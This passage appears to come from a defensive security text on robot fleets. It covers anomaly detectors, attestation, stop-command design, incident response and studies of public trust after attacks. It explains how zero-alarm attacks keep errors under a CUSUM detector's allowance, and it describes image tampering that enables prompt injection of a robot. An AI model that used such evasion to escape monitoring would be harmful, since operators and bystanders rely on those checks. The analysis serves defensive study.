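Physical limits reduce the harm a compromised robot can do, but someone still has to notice the compromise and stop the robot. The operator can check the robot's motion and software for signs of compromise. Each check misses attacks that the other may catch, and some attacks evade both.

### Comparing predicted with measured motion

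When the delivery robot's planner sets a target speed of 1.0 m/s past a bus stop, a simple model of the motors predicts the speed sensor's reading a tenth of a second later. A large difference between the predicted and actual readings suggests a fault or an attack.

The simplest test raises an alarm when a single error is too large, so it can miss a smaller error that persists. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, compared this kind of test with the cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, which also uses earlier errors. In a simple form, the rule is

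$$S_k = \max(0,\; S_{k-1} + |e_k| - b), \qquad S_0 = 0$$

where $e_k$ is the error in sample $k$ and $b$ is an allowance for the errors of ordinary driving. The detector raises an alarm when the total $S_k$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Because the total never falls below zero, a long period of normal driving cannot offset a later attack.

Suppose an intruder makes the wheels turn at 1.5 m/s when the planner has requested 1.0 m/s. The error is 0.5 m/s in every sample. With $b = 0.3$ and $\tau = 1$, each sample adds 0.2 to the total:

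| Sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The fifth total equals the threshold but doesn't exceed it, so the alarm comes at the sixth sample. At 10 samples a second, the robot has moved 0.9 m by then. It needs another 0.86 m to stop, so it could hit anyone within about 1.8 m of where it was when the attack began.

A cruder attack triggers the alarm sooner. If the wheels suddenly turned at 6 m/s, the first error would be 5 m/s and the alarm would come after one sample. But the robot would still need about 10 m to stop, so early detection doesn't replace a speed limit.

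The allowance has to exceed the average error in ordinary driving. Otherwise, as Murguia and Ruths explain, the total keeps growing until it crosses the threshold, however high that is. After choosing the allowance, the designer sets the threshold to give an acceptable rate of false alarms. *Graph-Spectral Fusion of Wavelet Packets and Higher-Order Statistics for Anomaly Detection* (2026) sets the allowance at the average for normal data, so random variation will eventually push the total over any threshold.

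Both settings also depend on the surroundings. In *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025), CUSUM performed poorly at some noise levels because its allowance needed recalibrating for each one. The delivery robot would have a similar problem when it moved from smooth paving to cobbles.

False alarms limit how sensitive the detector can be. *ViSTR-GP* (2025), a test of attack detection on robots, set each detector to a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%. At that rate per sample, the delivery robot would raise a false alarm every 20 seconds on average. Even one false alarm per robot per month, at ten hours' use a day, would mean about 17 a day across the fleet. The robot could therefore slow down at a lower threshold and stop only if the errors continued.

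In *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots*, Guo, Kim and colleagues (2017) tested a more elaborate detector on a small wheeled robot with three sensors. The detector compared each sensor's readings with a prediction based on the robot's commands, so it could identify two sensors giving false readings when a majority vote would have rejected the correct one. In 20 experiments, its average rates of false alarms and missed attacks were both below 1%, and the average detection delay for each attack was at most 0.40 s.

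They assumed that the planner, which also ran the detector, was trustworthy. An intruder with control of the delivery robot's main computer could switch such a detector off. The detector should therefore run on separate hardware, with its own speed sensor.

### Attacks that never raise the alarm

An attacker who holds the error at 0.3 m/s adds nothing to the detector's total, so the detector never raises an alarm. For example, the attacker could falsify the delivery robot's position so that the robot seems to be drifting left at 0.3 m/s. The robot would steer right to correct the false drift, and after ten seconds it would be 3 m off course, far enough to leave most pavements.

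Murguia and Ruths call these zero-alarm attacks. An attacker can do slightly more damage by first raising the total to the threshold. A single error of 1.3 m/s would raise it to 1.0, and errors of 0.3 m/s would then hold it there indefinitely.

*Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) adds a test of whether the errors look random. Normal errors fall on both sides of zero, so a steady drift to one side is suspicious even if it is small. The attacker would have to offset large errors in one direction with others in the opposite direction, which reduces the damage but doesn't make the attack impossible.

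Some attacks cannot be detected from a robot's own data. In *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems*, Anand, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) explain that an attacker who knows the system fully and can alter both its commands and its sensor readings can mount a provably undetectable attack. The attacker changes the robot's motion and then subtracts the effect of that change from the readings.

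An independent measurement can help detect a compromise. *ViSTR-GP* replayed old data from a robot while moving the robot's working end 0.2 to 5 cm off its proper path, and checked the data against camera images. A fixed camera is practical in a factory but would not cover a delivery robot's whole route.

Comparing motion with commands also misses a compromised planner. If the planner commands the robot to drive at someone and the robot does so, the measured motion matches the prediction. The designer should therefore assume that the detector will miss the attack and work out how much harm the robot could still do. On the delivery robot, the independent limiter keeps the speed to 1.5 m/s or less and the downward-facing sensor stops the wheels at a kerb, whether or not anyone has detected the attack.

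### Proving what software is running

Motion checks cannot find altered software that an intruder has installed but not yet used. Remote attestation, by which a device proves what software it holds, may find it while the robot is still in the depot. Caulfield, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes (2024), in *On the Verification of Control Flow Attestation Evidence*, describe four steps:

1. A trusted computer, the verifier, sends the robot a challenge.
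2. The robot computes a short code from the challenge and the contents of its program memory, using a secret key.
3. The robot returns the code in a report.
4. The verifier compares it with the code that the approved software should produce.

If each challenge is new, an intruder cannot reuse an old report. The key must be stored in protected hardware, because altered software could forge a report if it could read the key. A third party can then act on the result. IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an internet standards document, calls this third party the relying party. For the delivery fleet, it might be the service that decides which robots may leave the depot.

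Basic attestation misses attacks that leave the program unchanged. An intruder can exploit a memory flaw to make existing pieces of code run in an order the programmer never intended. Control-flow attestation addresses this by also recording the path the program took. If the robot sends only a condensed value for the whole path, the verifier can tell that something went wrong but not where. A full record takes more storage, but an engineer can use it to find the instruction that needs repair.

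Neither version of attestation detects hostile input to intact software. A robot that obeys a misleading road sign is still running the approved program, possibly along an approved execution path. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026) describes a device on a camera's cable that changes the images before any software receives them. Including the images in the attestation report would only prove that the robot had received the altered versions. Attestation therefore helps against many integrity breaches but does little against prompt injection.

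A report also ages. Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action*, studied an emergency vehicle that asks a roadside computer to change the traffic lights. The roadside computer has to show that its own software is intact, that the evidence for this is recent, and that its decision will arrive in time. They calculate the time available as

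$$D = \frac{d}{v}$$

where $d$ is the distance to the junction and $v$ is the vehicle's speed. They also reject evidence older than $D$. If the delivery robot requested a green light from 15 m away at 1.5 m/s, $D$ would be 10 seconds. A crossing controller that last proved its integrity 12 seconds earlier would have to refuse.

The system labels that refusal "stale", and has separate labels for tampering and for a late decision. The distinction is useful because stale evidence needs a new check, while tampering needs an investigation. The study combined a simulated road with real security hardware. A model that ignored security delays approved every condition, but the measurements supported only three quarters of them. All the refusals were for stale evidence, which the policy made likely because any decision late enough to miss the deadline also counted as stale. More frequent checks would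 help without new hardware, but an intruder could still act between checks.

### The Vision 60 and the operator's stop command

Anyone near a robot should be able to stop it, but very few people should be able to steer or restart it. As described earlier, outsiders could steer Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, trigger its emergency stop and lock out the operator. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) traces this to flaws in version 5.5.0 of the control app. Outsiders could also watch the robot's cameras and manage its sensors. A third flaw let someone with a modified app join the operator's session unnoticed and partly interact with the robot.

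The lockout is the worst of these for a bystander, because the operator may see the danger but be unable to stop the robot. Outsiders could also send the "play" command. Owners should find out whether this would restart a robot after an emergency stop, because the advisory does not specify.

The flaws have severity scores of 8.7, 7.7 and 8.7 out of 10. All three scores were calculated on the assumption that the flaws affect no system beyond the robot, so they are a poor guide to the danger to someone standing beside it.

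A stop command sent by the same route as the steering commands is vulnerable to the same attack. A better design lets the robot move only while it keeps receiving permission. The delivery fleet's server could send each robot a signed, numbered permission every second, and the limiter could cut drive power after two seconds without a new one. The limiter has no network connection, so the main computer would have to pass the permissions on. A compromised computer could stop the robot by withholding permissions, but it could not forge them or reuse old ones.

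At 1.5 m/s, the robot could travel 3 m before the permission expired, so the expiry is a backup for the bumper and the stop button. Anyone who jams the radio link can also stop the robot, as can a gap in mobile coverage. An immediate stop is acceptable on a pavement but not for a four-legged robot on stairs, which would first have to reach a stable position.

### Who may stop the robot

For the delivery robot, a sensible division of authority would be:

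| Person | What they may stop | How | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote operator | Any robot they supervise | Withhold its permission to move | Takes up to two seconds, plus braking |
| Fleet manager | Any group of robots, or all 500 | Withhold permission from the group | Some robots stop in the road |
| Bystander | The robot beside them | Press a button on the casing | They have to reach it |
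| Police officer | The robot beside them | Press the same button, or phone the fleet manager | The call may take too long |

Adding a wireless master key for the police would be a mistake. Many officers would need a copy, and a thief could use one stolen copy to stop robots throughout the city.

Standards don't settle whether a robot should have a stop button that the public can use. *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces* argues that EN ISO 13482:2014, the safety standard for personal care robots, lacks requirements to protect pedestrians and bystanders.

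The delivery robot should have a stop button, even though people may press it for fun. If pranksters stopped each of the 500 robots once a week, and each restart took an employee five minutes, staff would spend about six hours a day restarting robots. Someone might also stop a robot on a crossing. These are real drawbacks, but a false stop on a pavement usually delays a meal, whereas a missing button could leave a person pinned against a wall.

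The button should connect directly to the limiter so that a remote command can't release it, as one reportedly could on Hollister's mower. After the button is released, the robot should stay stopped until the operator agrees to restart it. Large numbers on the casing would help a caller identify the right machine. A member of the team drafting an international standard for pavement robots told Traffic Technology Today that he was working on marks and signals to identify robots, so that monitoring systems could spot one that wasn't scheduled to be there.

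Software agents have no casing to hold a stop button, so outsiders need another way to stop them. Each message from a café's purchasing agent, for example, could include a link that blocks further messages to that recipient and alerts the owner. The owner should be able to revoke the agent's access at the mail server and the payment provider, since a hijacked agent may ignore an instruction to stop.

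### The danger of a fleet-wide stop

On 31 March 2026, more than a hundred of Baidu's Apollo Go driverless taxis froze at the same time in Wuhan. Some stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, and passengers were stuck for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026). Caixin Global (2026) reported minor collisions but no injuries, and police suspected a system failure, not an attack. An attacker who captured a fleet-wide stop command could cause the same disruption deliberately.

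The passengers also needed someone to answer their calls. In City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*, one man said that trucks were speeding past on both sides of his car while the emergency call system failed to connect him. If a whole fleet can stop at once, its operator needs enough staff to handle hundreds of simultaneous calls.

Suppose each of the delivery fleet's 500 robots spends 3% of its time crossing roads. A fleet-wide stop would leave about 15 of them in the road, where they would endanger drivers and cyclists. Without the stop, an intruder who controlled all 500 could keep driving them at people. The stop is therefore worth having on slow pavement robots, even though someone might take control of it. If the robots still seem to be behaving normally, the manager can give those on a crossing another 15 seconds to reach the kerb.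 Stopping in place is much harder to justify for cars on fast roads, and the stop command should normally send them to a safe place first.

An attacker who takes control of the emergency stop must not be able to use it to restart the robots. Slides by students at Carnegie Mellon University (2021) quote a safety rule for wireless emergency stops. Unless the person with the stop device can see the whole area it controls, the machine must also have a fixed reset device on or around it, to make sure that the reason for the stop has gone. Under that rule, someone would have to visit each delivery robot. At ten minutes per robot, 20 employees would need about four hours to restart the fleet. These visits would be expensive, but requiring them makes a remote mass restart impossible.

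### The order of the response

Once a robot is under suspicion, the operator should follow these steps without waiting for proof of an attack:

1. Make people safe. Stop the robot, free anyone it has trapped, call medical help if necessary and move the robot out of the road.
2. Isolate it. Block its account at the fleet service and keep it out of radio range of other robots. Cut the power to the motors but leave the computer on if possible, because switching it off may erase evidence.
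3. Warn those exposed. Tell people nearby, customers whose data may have leaked and other operators of the same model what they should do. The warning doesn't need to include details that would help someone repeat the attack.
4. Preserve evidence. Copy the memory, logs and sensor recordings before anyone repairs the robot.
5. Replace credentials. Cancel every password, key and certificate that the intruder could have read, then check that the old ones no longer work.
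6. Reinstall the software from a trusted source.
7. Test the robot, including its response to the original attack.
8. Return it to service in stages.

If the intruder is still active, the operator should cancel the old credentials as part of isolation, but should put new ones on the robot only after reinstalling its software, because the intruder could otherwise read those too. The operator should also test that each cancellation worked. In February 2026, for example, Cline deleted the wrong publishing credential.

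Evidence is often missing because nobody planned to collect it. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* analyses a robot system whose main components don't keep signed, tamper-resistant logs, so after an accident an investigator could not establish whether an unsafe movement came from the operator, the language model, a sensor or someone on the network. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems*, a technical report on robots in public places, covers a journey data recorder for analysing incidents. On the delivery robot, the recorder should be part of the limiter, and the main computer should be able to add entries but not delete them.

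A factory reset may not be a reliable way to restore clean software. IOActive says the ransomware it demonstrated on SoftBank's NAO and Pepper robots in 2018 disabled their factory reset. To restore a delivery robot, a technician should instead connect it by cable, erase its storage and install a signed copy of the software that the manufacturer has checked. The robot should stay out of service until the flaw that let the intruder in is fixed.

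### How makers have responded

An operator usually depends on the manufacturer for repairs, and manufacturers' records vary widely. Ghost Robotics' public record is poor. An earlier advisory with the same title, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), described how an attacker could impersonate the operator's tablet and take full control of the robot. It listed no solution, and neither did the advisory that followed nine months later. Ghost Robotics may have made repairs without announcing them, but an owner can't rely on an undocumented repair. Until a documented one is available, the owner should keep the robot away from the public or fit a separate means of stopping it safely.

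Unitree has handled vulnerability reports both badly and well. It stopped replying to the researchers behind UniPwn in 2025, but a year later it fixed its cloud service before Olivier Laflamme published UniBLEed. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Laflamme praised the company's security team for responding quickly and received $6,700 in rewards. SharkNinja's fix required nothing from owners, but it took 20 weeks.

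Hypershell refuses outside reports, so a researcher who finds a way to reverse its exoskeleton's motors has no official way to warn the company. Even a manufacturer that promises a repair may not make it. According to IOActive, four of the six manufacturers it contacted in 2017 replied, but two promised repairs they never made and one flaw took more than a year to fix. Before buying a fleet, an operator should ask where researchers can report flaws and how long the manufacturer took to repair the last few.

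### Testing and gradual return

Feng and colleagues suggest measuring a robot's ability to recover by introducing faults, then recording how often its fallback routines succeed and how long they take. For the delivery robot, a tester could falsify a sensor's readings, block the operator's link and repeat the original attack on a closed course.

A few successful stops prove little. If each test were independent, with the same chance $p$ of failure, the number of successes in a row needed for 95% confidence that $p$ is below 1% would be

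$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 299$$

Twelve successes would show only that the failure rate is probably below 22%. Even 299 successes are evidence only about faults and the attacks in the test, not about new kinds of attack.

The operator could then return the robots in the same stages as a software update, spending a week on each of the first two. Suppose a remaining fault appears on average once in 500 robot-days, or about once a day across the full fleet. A week with five robots and a week with 50 amount to 385 robot-days, so the chance of seeing the fault before the full return is

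$$1 - \left(1-\frac{1}{500}\right)^{385} \approx 54\%$$

An intruder could also wait to act until all the robots are back in service. The operator should therefore keep the motion checks running, and could limit the robots to 1 m/s for the first few weeks.

A regulator may also delay the return or restrict the operator's expansion. After the Wuhan stoppage, China suspended new licences for highly automated vehicles and required local governments to strengthen safety reviews, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). The suspension covered Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide, whose cars had not caused the stoppage.

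## How a compromise changes trust and how trust is restored

After an attack, an operator can clean a robot, test it and put it back on the street, but it cannot control whether people rely on the robot again. Customers may close their accounts, and pedestrians may step into the road to keep away from it. Trusting the robot too early can be more dangerous, because people who feel reassured before it is safe will walk closer to it than they should.

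### Trust and calibration

In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues define trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable and act on another's decisions when there is a risk. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Someone who walks in front of a delivery robot that brakes dependably trusts it about the right amount. If an intruder has disabled the brakes, walking in front of it is a serious mistake.

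More trust is not always better. Ewart de Visser of the US Air Force Academy, quoted in George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it*, says that trust "must be calibrated rather than simply maximized". De Visser helped run an experiment in which 50 men talked with a humanoid robot that later began interrupting them and reasoning badly. Their trust fell faster when the robot had made eye contact and gestured than when it had said the same words while staying still. The friendly manner had raised their expectations without making the robot more reliable.

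The definition fits bystanders awkwardly because it assumes some willingness. A pedestrian on a narrow pavement may have no practical way to avoid a robot, so walking past it is weak evidence that they trust it.

### What a hack gives people reason to doubt

Kox and colleagues distinguish several beliefs that support trust. People who believe in a system's ability think it has the skill to do the job, and people who believe in its integrity think it keeps to principles they find acceptable. (In "integrity breach", the word instead refers to whether software or data has been altered.) They also measure benevolence, the belief that the system's priorities match one's own.

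A hack damages trust in a system's ability because past performance is a poor guide to future behavior once an intruder has changed the software. For example, a delivery robot's ten thousand safe trips are good evidence about its next trip only while it runs the software it used on those trips. The hack also casts doubt on the maker's ability to keep intruders out.

Whether a compromise damages people's belief in integrity depends mostly on what the maker and operator knew and did, because the robot itself has no principles to betray. A company betrays its principles if it leaves a known flaw open or hides an attack.

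In the experiment by Kox and colleagues, people carried out a simulated military mission with a virtual human or robot partner that led the way and warned of danger. After they ran into a hazard, the partner explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk. Explaining the error repaired all three beliefs, while explaining the choice repaired only belief in the partner's ability. Whether the partner was a virtual human or a robot made no difference.

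Nobody hacked the partner, so the result applies to a compromise only by analogy. Leaving a reported flaw unfixed is more like a deliberate choice, whereas a flaw nobody knew about is more like an error. Cline, for example, took more than five weeks to act on the reported weakness in its bug-sorting agent. If the analogy holds, its users would find that delay harder to forgive than the original mistake.

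### Trust in a car after a simulated attack

The most detailed direct evidence comes from three online experiments that Marcinkiewicz, Zhang and colleagues, a team led from Cardiff University, reported in *Trust and blame in autonomous vehicles* (March 2026). In the first, 163 people in the UK read a review of a self-driving car and then watched an animation filmed from inside it. The car followed or overtook a bus five times. During the fifth encounter, the dashboard flashed and moved strangely and an alarm beeped. The researchers then told participants that this was a cyber attack and described how the company had responded.

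Participants gave ratings from 0 to 100. The effect size $d$ is the change divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, a $d$ of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Rating | Before | After | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in this car | 79.7 | 34.2 | 1.99 |
| Trust in the company behind it | 69.6 | 33.2 | 1.51 |
| Intention to use any self-driving car | 49.8 | 42.6 | 0.22 |
| Trust in self-driving cars in general | 36.6 | 41.1 | 0.16 |

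Participants' trust in the attacked car fell sharply, but their intention to use self-driving cars fell only slightly, and their general trust in such cars rose. Watching four uneventful encounters may have reassured them. The study had no comparison group that watched the same journey without an attack, so its results can't show whether this is the reason.

The team repeated the experiment with 155 people in the UK and 155 in Japan, matched for age, gender and attitudes to self-driving cars. Trust in the car fell from 76.2 to 32.2 in the UK and from 65.8 to 35.7 in Japan. So the large drop isn't limited to one group of volunteers, though all three experiments used the same kind of animation. The car drove safely and legally throughout, so the results don't show how people would react if an attack sent it towards a pedestrian.

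The company's response clearly affected trust. Half the participants read that it had followed a recovery plan, isolated the incident, reported it promptly, and informed and compensated customers. The others read that it had done none of these things. In the first experiment, average trust in the car ended at about 44 after the good response and 25 after the bad one. Trust in the company differed more, at about 48 and 18.

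That pattern would make sense if the response mainly affected belief in the company's integrity. But isolating an incident takes ability, while reporting it promptly is more a matter of honesty. The experiment always changed both together, so it can't separate their effects. Even after a good response, trust in the car remained far below its starting level of about 80.

A bad response made people blame the company more for the attack itself, even though the response came afterwards. In the first experiment, agreement that the company was most to blame averaged about 70 after a bad response and 56 after a good one. Ratings of blame are therefore a poor guide to who could have prevented an attack.

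The review at the start included a star rating for cyber security. In the first experiment the rating made no significant difference to initial trust in the car, and participants' comments suggested that many had not understood the word "cyber". When the researchers added a definition, people in both countries trusted a highly rated car more before they had seen it drive. Whether trust based on such a rating matches the car's actual security depends on what the raters have tested.

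### Whether one attack could end trust

*One cyberattack could kill trust in autonomous vehicles*, an article from the University of New South Wales, makes the much stronger claim that after a hack today, most people tested "would never get in one again". It bases this on research in the UK and Japan and emerging evidence from Australia. The article draws on the work of Phil Morgan, a Cardiff psychologist who also co-authored the three experiments, and cites the paper as still under review.

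The published figures do not support "never". Participants rated how likely they were to use a self-driving car, and in the first experiment the average rating fell by about 7 points out of 100. A minority could have given up on the technology, but the average would have fallen much further if a majority had. The article gives no sample size or results for Australia. Morgan, as quoted, was more cautious and said that chances are "a lot of people" would refuse.

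A more realistic simulation produced a larger fall. Alam, Sabaliauskaite and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centric Impacts of Cyberattacks on Autonomous Vehicle User Interactions*, put 50 people in the passenger seat of a full-size driving simulator for three robotaxi rides through a virtual Coventry. One ride was normal. In another, the car changed its route without explanation. In the remaining ride, the passenger's tablet froze and displayed a demand for money to continue the trip. The order of the rides varied between participants, who rated each one from 1 to 5.

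| Rating | Normal ride | Changed route | Ransom demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | 3.78 | 2.64 | 2.29 |
| Trust | 3.42 | 2.79 | 2.62 |
| Intention to use the service | 2.98 | 2.21 | 1.92 |

The ransom demand lowered participants' intention to use driverless ride-hailing by about a quarter of the scale's range, compared with a fourteenth in the first Cardiff experiment. Sitting in a simulator is more vivid than watching an animation, and the questions were about the service participants had just seen fail instead of self-driving cars in general. Each person also experienced both normal and attacked rides, so they could probably guess what the researchers expected. Most participants were under 31, and four in five had a master's degree or a doctorate.

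All these figures are stated intentions, and behavioural evidence is scarcer. In *Under pressure* (Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell, 2023), 38 people rode in a simulated self-driving car that let them take over. They took control more often after a ransomware message than after the turn signals disappeared from the screens without warning. This shows that a visible attack changes what people do within minutes, but it doesn't show that they avoid self-driving cars afterwards.

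The study also shows how a loss of trust can endanger bystanders. Participants who took over kept the car in its lane less well than the automation had. If an attack affects only a screen, a frightened driver who grabs the wheel may endanger a cyclist alongside more than the hacked car would have.

One attack could well end trust in a particar car or company. The claim that it would end trust in the whole technology is currently extrapolated from people's intentions, which changed slightly in the Cardiff work's best measurement of them.

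### What people outside the vehicle think

The studies of attacks asked passengers and potential customers. The closest evidence about people outside the vehicle comes from an accident that involved no attacker. On 18 March 2018, an automated test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. A survey of American adults about how pedestrians, cyclists and others see automated vehicles happened to be running at the time. It had opened about two weeks before the crash and ran until 30 April. *Automated Vehicle Failure* (Tapiro, Wyman and colleagues, 2022) analysed the 1,409 responses by date.

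General impression, trust, acceptance and perceived safety all fell significantly after the crash. The first three returned to their earlier levels after about a month. Perceived safety had not recovered when the survey closed, six weeks after the death.

The recovery weakens the idea that a single failure must end public trust, but it does not show that trust had become better calibrated, because news coverage may just have faded. An attack could have a longer effect, since people might expect the attacker to try again. The lasting drop in perceived safety matters most for bystanders, because someone can approve of a technology and still feel unsafe crossing in front of it.

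Bystanders are also likely to be angry at companies and governments, though others may be legally liable. In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles* (2020), 396 people assigned blame for imaginary collisions between vehicles and pedestrians. When the vehicle was fully autonomous, they put little blame on its user and a great deal on its manufacturer and the government.

### Trust when the machine works again

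Restored performance can rebuild trust quickly, at least in a laboratory. In *Simulated robotic device malfunctions resembling malicious cyberattacks impact human perception of trust* (2019), Abd, Gonzalez and colleagues asked ten able-bodied volunteers to control a prosthetic hand on a robot arm with signals from their own forearm muscles. The volunteers moved a bottle ten times. In some trials, the researchers reversed the control signals, so the movement that should have closed the hand no longer worked. In the worst trials, they also switched off an armband that let the volunteers feel what the hand was gripping.

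Trust, rated from 1 to 5, fell during the malfunctions and returned to roughly its original level over the next three normal deliveries. When the faults returned, trust fell again and then recovered. In a parallel experiment, 20 other people took bottles from a two-armed Baxter robot that sometimes delivered them to the wrong place or dropped them. Drops reduced trust significantly, but by the end of the session trust was close to its starting level.

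These experiments probably make trust look easier to restore than it would be after a real attack. The volunteers experienced malfunctions that resembled the effects of hacking, and the researchers did not tell them beforehand which trials would go wrong. The volunteers had little reason to wonder whether an intruder still had access to the arm, and they did not depend on it after the session. With only ten people in each comparison, the researchers could also have missed a modest lasting loss of trust.

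Marcinkiewicz and colleagues cite a 2024 driving simulator study by Cherin Lim and others in which trust dropped sharply after a cyber attack and recovered only partly once the car was driving without errors again. Someone who believes the car was attacked still has reason to doubt it after several good trips, because an intruder could be waiting to act.

### Explanations, apologies and denials

Experiments with ordinary robot failures compare the messages an operator might send afterward. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025), participants in an online task chose 60 times whether to let a hospital robot deliver medicine alone or to steer it themselves. The robot succeeded in 75% of its solo deliveries. After a failure, it gave a short explanation, a long explanation, an apology with a promise, or a denial.

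The researchers analysed the choices of 16 people with a model in which trust is either high or low. They estimated how likely each event was to keep high trust high or to turn low trust into high trust:

| Event | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Successful delivery | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Failure, then denial | 0.88 | 0 |
| Failure, then short explanation | 0.83 | 0 |
| Failure, then long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 |
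| Failure, then apology and promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |

Denial best preserved trust that people already had, but it did nothing for those who had lost it. A long explanation sometimes won them back, perhaps because it also described a repair, such as a member of staff cleaning the robot's camera. Good performance worked better than any message. In this model, ten successful deliveries in a row would turn low trust into high trust with a probability of

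$$1-(1-0.21)^{10}\approx 0.91$$

Restoring trust requires people to keep using the robot, because someone who stops using a machine after an attack gets no new evidence about it. When people steered the robot themselves, low trust never became high.

The experiment's scoring reveals a problem with judging a message by how much trust it preserves. A successful solo delivery earned 50 points, a failed one cost 100, and steering earned 30. With success probability $p$, letting the robot go alone earned an average of

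$$50p-100(1-p)=150p-100$$

The expected score from a solo delivery exceeds the 30 points from steering only if $p$ is above about 0.87. At the robot's actual success rate of 0.75, a solo delivery earned 12.5 points on average, so a participant who wanted the highest score should always have steered. By keeping trust high, the denials encouraged people to rely on a robot that failed too often to justify it.

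Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, in *I Don’t Believe You*, got a different result for denial. They had 82 people play a shooting game against a small humanoid robot. The robot promised not to freeze the player's spaceship, then did so. It either exclaimed that it had hit the wrong button, which suggested incompetence, or celebrated, which suggested bad faith. After the round, it apologised or denied having done it. At the next opportunity, participants could freeze the robot's ship in return:

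| What the robot first said | Then apologised | Then denied it |
|---|---|---|
| "Wrong button" | 14.3% retaliated | 28.6% retaliated |
| Celebration | 30.0% retaliated | 60.0% retaliated |

The groups no longer differed clearly at later opportunities. People who heard the celebration followed by a denial were the most likely to retaliate, but in a questionnaire after the game they did not report significantly less trust than the other groups.

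Studies often disagree about whether an apology from a robot restores trust. In *Having The Right Attitude*, Esterwood and Robert (2022) counted three studies in which it did and three in which it did not. They later combined the results of 22 studies and found that apologies don't always work, according to *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025).

Results differ partly because researchers use the same word for different messages. An apology might include an admission of fault, a promise, or neither. Participants also start from different levels of trust, which matters if denial can preserve trust but not rebuild it. The studies also test different failures, from a wrong room number to a broken promise, and measure trust in different ways. Sebo and colleagues would have reached a different conclusion about denial if they had used only the questionnaire. Some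 of the remaining disagreement is probably due to chance, since only 16 or 20 people heard each kind of message.

### Why denying a real compromise is dangerous

Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denials that deceive people, though an operator might read their figures and decide to deny an attack. The denials in their experiment blamed outside causes, such as wrong room information, and nobody produced evidence to the contrary.

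A real compromise is hard to hide, since the intruder knows about it and a security researcher may find it. Sebo and colleagues cite earlier research in which people accused of dishonesty were trusted less if they denied it and were later caught lying than if they apologized. A lie also turns a doubt about ability into a doubt about integrity, which the experiment by Kox and colleagues suggests is harder to repair.

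The more serious objection to denying a compromise is that it can put people in physical danger. Suppose a delivery robot knocks someone down after an intruder changes its braking, and the operator blames a wet pavement. If people believe this, pedestrians will keep walking close to the operator's other 499 robots and other operators of the same model won't check theirs, so the denial will do more harm than if nobody had believed it.

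An intruder who controls the robot may also control its voice and screen, and could make it apologise and claim that an engineer has fixed it. The operator should therefore share news about a compromise through a channel the robot can't alter, such as a phone line or web page listed on the casing.

If someone mistakes a flat battery for an attack, the operator should deny the attack and show the evidence. In the first hours, however, the operator can usually say honestly only that it has stopped the robots because they behaved unexpectedly and that it does not yet know why they did.

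### Reputation scores between machines

Robots and software agents that exchange information can keep a numerical form of trust. Each delivery robot could score the others on their reports of obstacles, counting a report as good when its own sensors later confirm it and as harmful when they contradict it. With $g$ good acts and $b$ harmful ones, a simple reputation score is

$$s=\frac{g+1}{g+b+2}$$

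A robot with no history scores 0.5. After 98 good acts, it scores $99/100=0.99$. If an intruder then takes over and the robot commits ten harmful acts in a row, its score is still $99/110=0.90$. Another robot that accepts reports from any robot scoring at least 0.7 would keep accepting the compromised robot's reports until its 42nd harmful act.

The score falls so slowly because the formula treats all 108 acts as equally good evidence of one unchanging tendency, whereas a compromise changes that tendency suddenly. The usual remedy is to discount old evidence by multiplying both totals by a factor below 1 before adding each new act. Alternatively, the designer can apply the discount only when a harmful act occurs, so that good behaviour still builds up a long record.

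| Rule | After 98 good acts | After one harmful act | After ten harmful acts | Harmful acts needed to fall below 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 42 |
| Factor of 0.95 at every act | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 7 |
| Factor of 0.7 at every act | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 1 |
| Factor of 0.7 at harmful acts only | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 7 |

Discounting by 0.7 at every act catches the intruder at once, but it treats an honest robot's chance error the same way. Suppose each of the 500 robots shares 100 reports a day and 1% of those reports are honest mistakes. Honest robots would then fall below the threshold about 500 times a day. Most would return above it after two good reports, but until then other robots would ignore their warnings, including accurate ones about a car.

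Discounting only when a robot acts harmfully penalizes honest robots less. A single error lowers the score from 0.99 to 0.97, while ten harmful acts still lower it to 0.47. But seven accurate reports would then raise a compromised robot's score back above 0.7, so an intruder could alternate between accurate reports and harmful acts. A suspect robot therefore still needs to be isolated, and it should not be able to regain trust while the intruder is in control.

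No version of the trust score prevents a robot's first harmful act, so even a perfect score doesn't justify relaxing the rule that a robot's report can only make other robots more cautious. The score is also unreliable if compromised robots can rate others, because they can rate each other highly and give low ratings to robots that contradict them.

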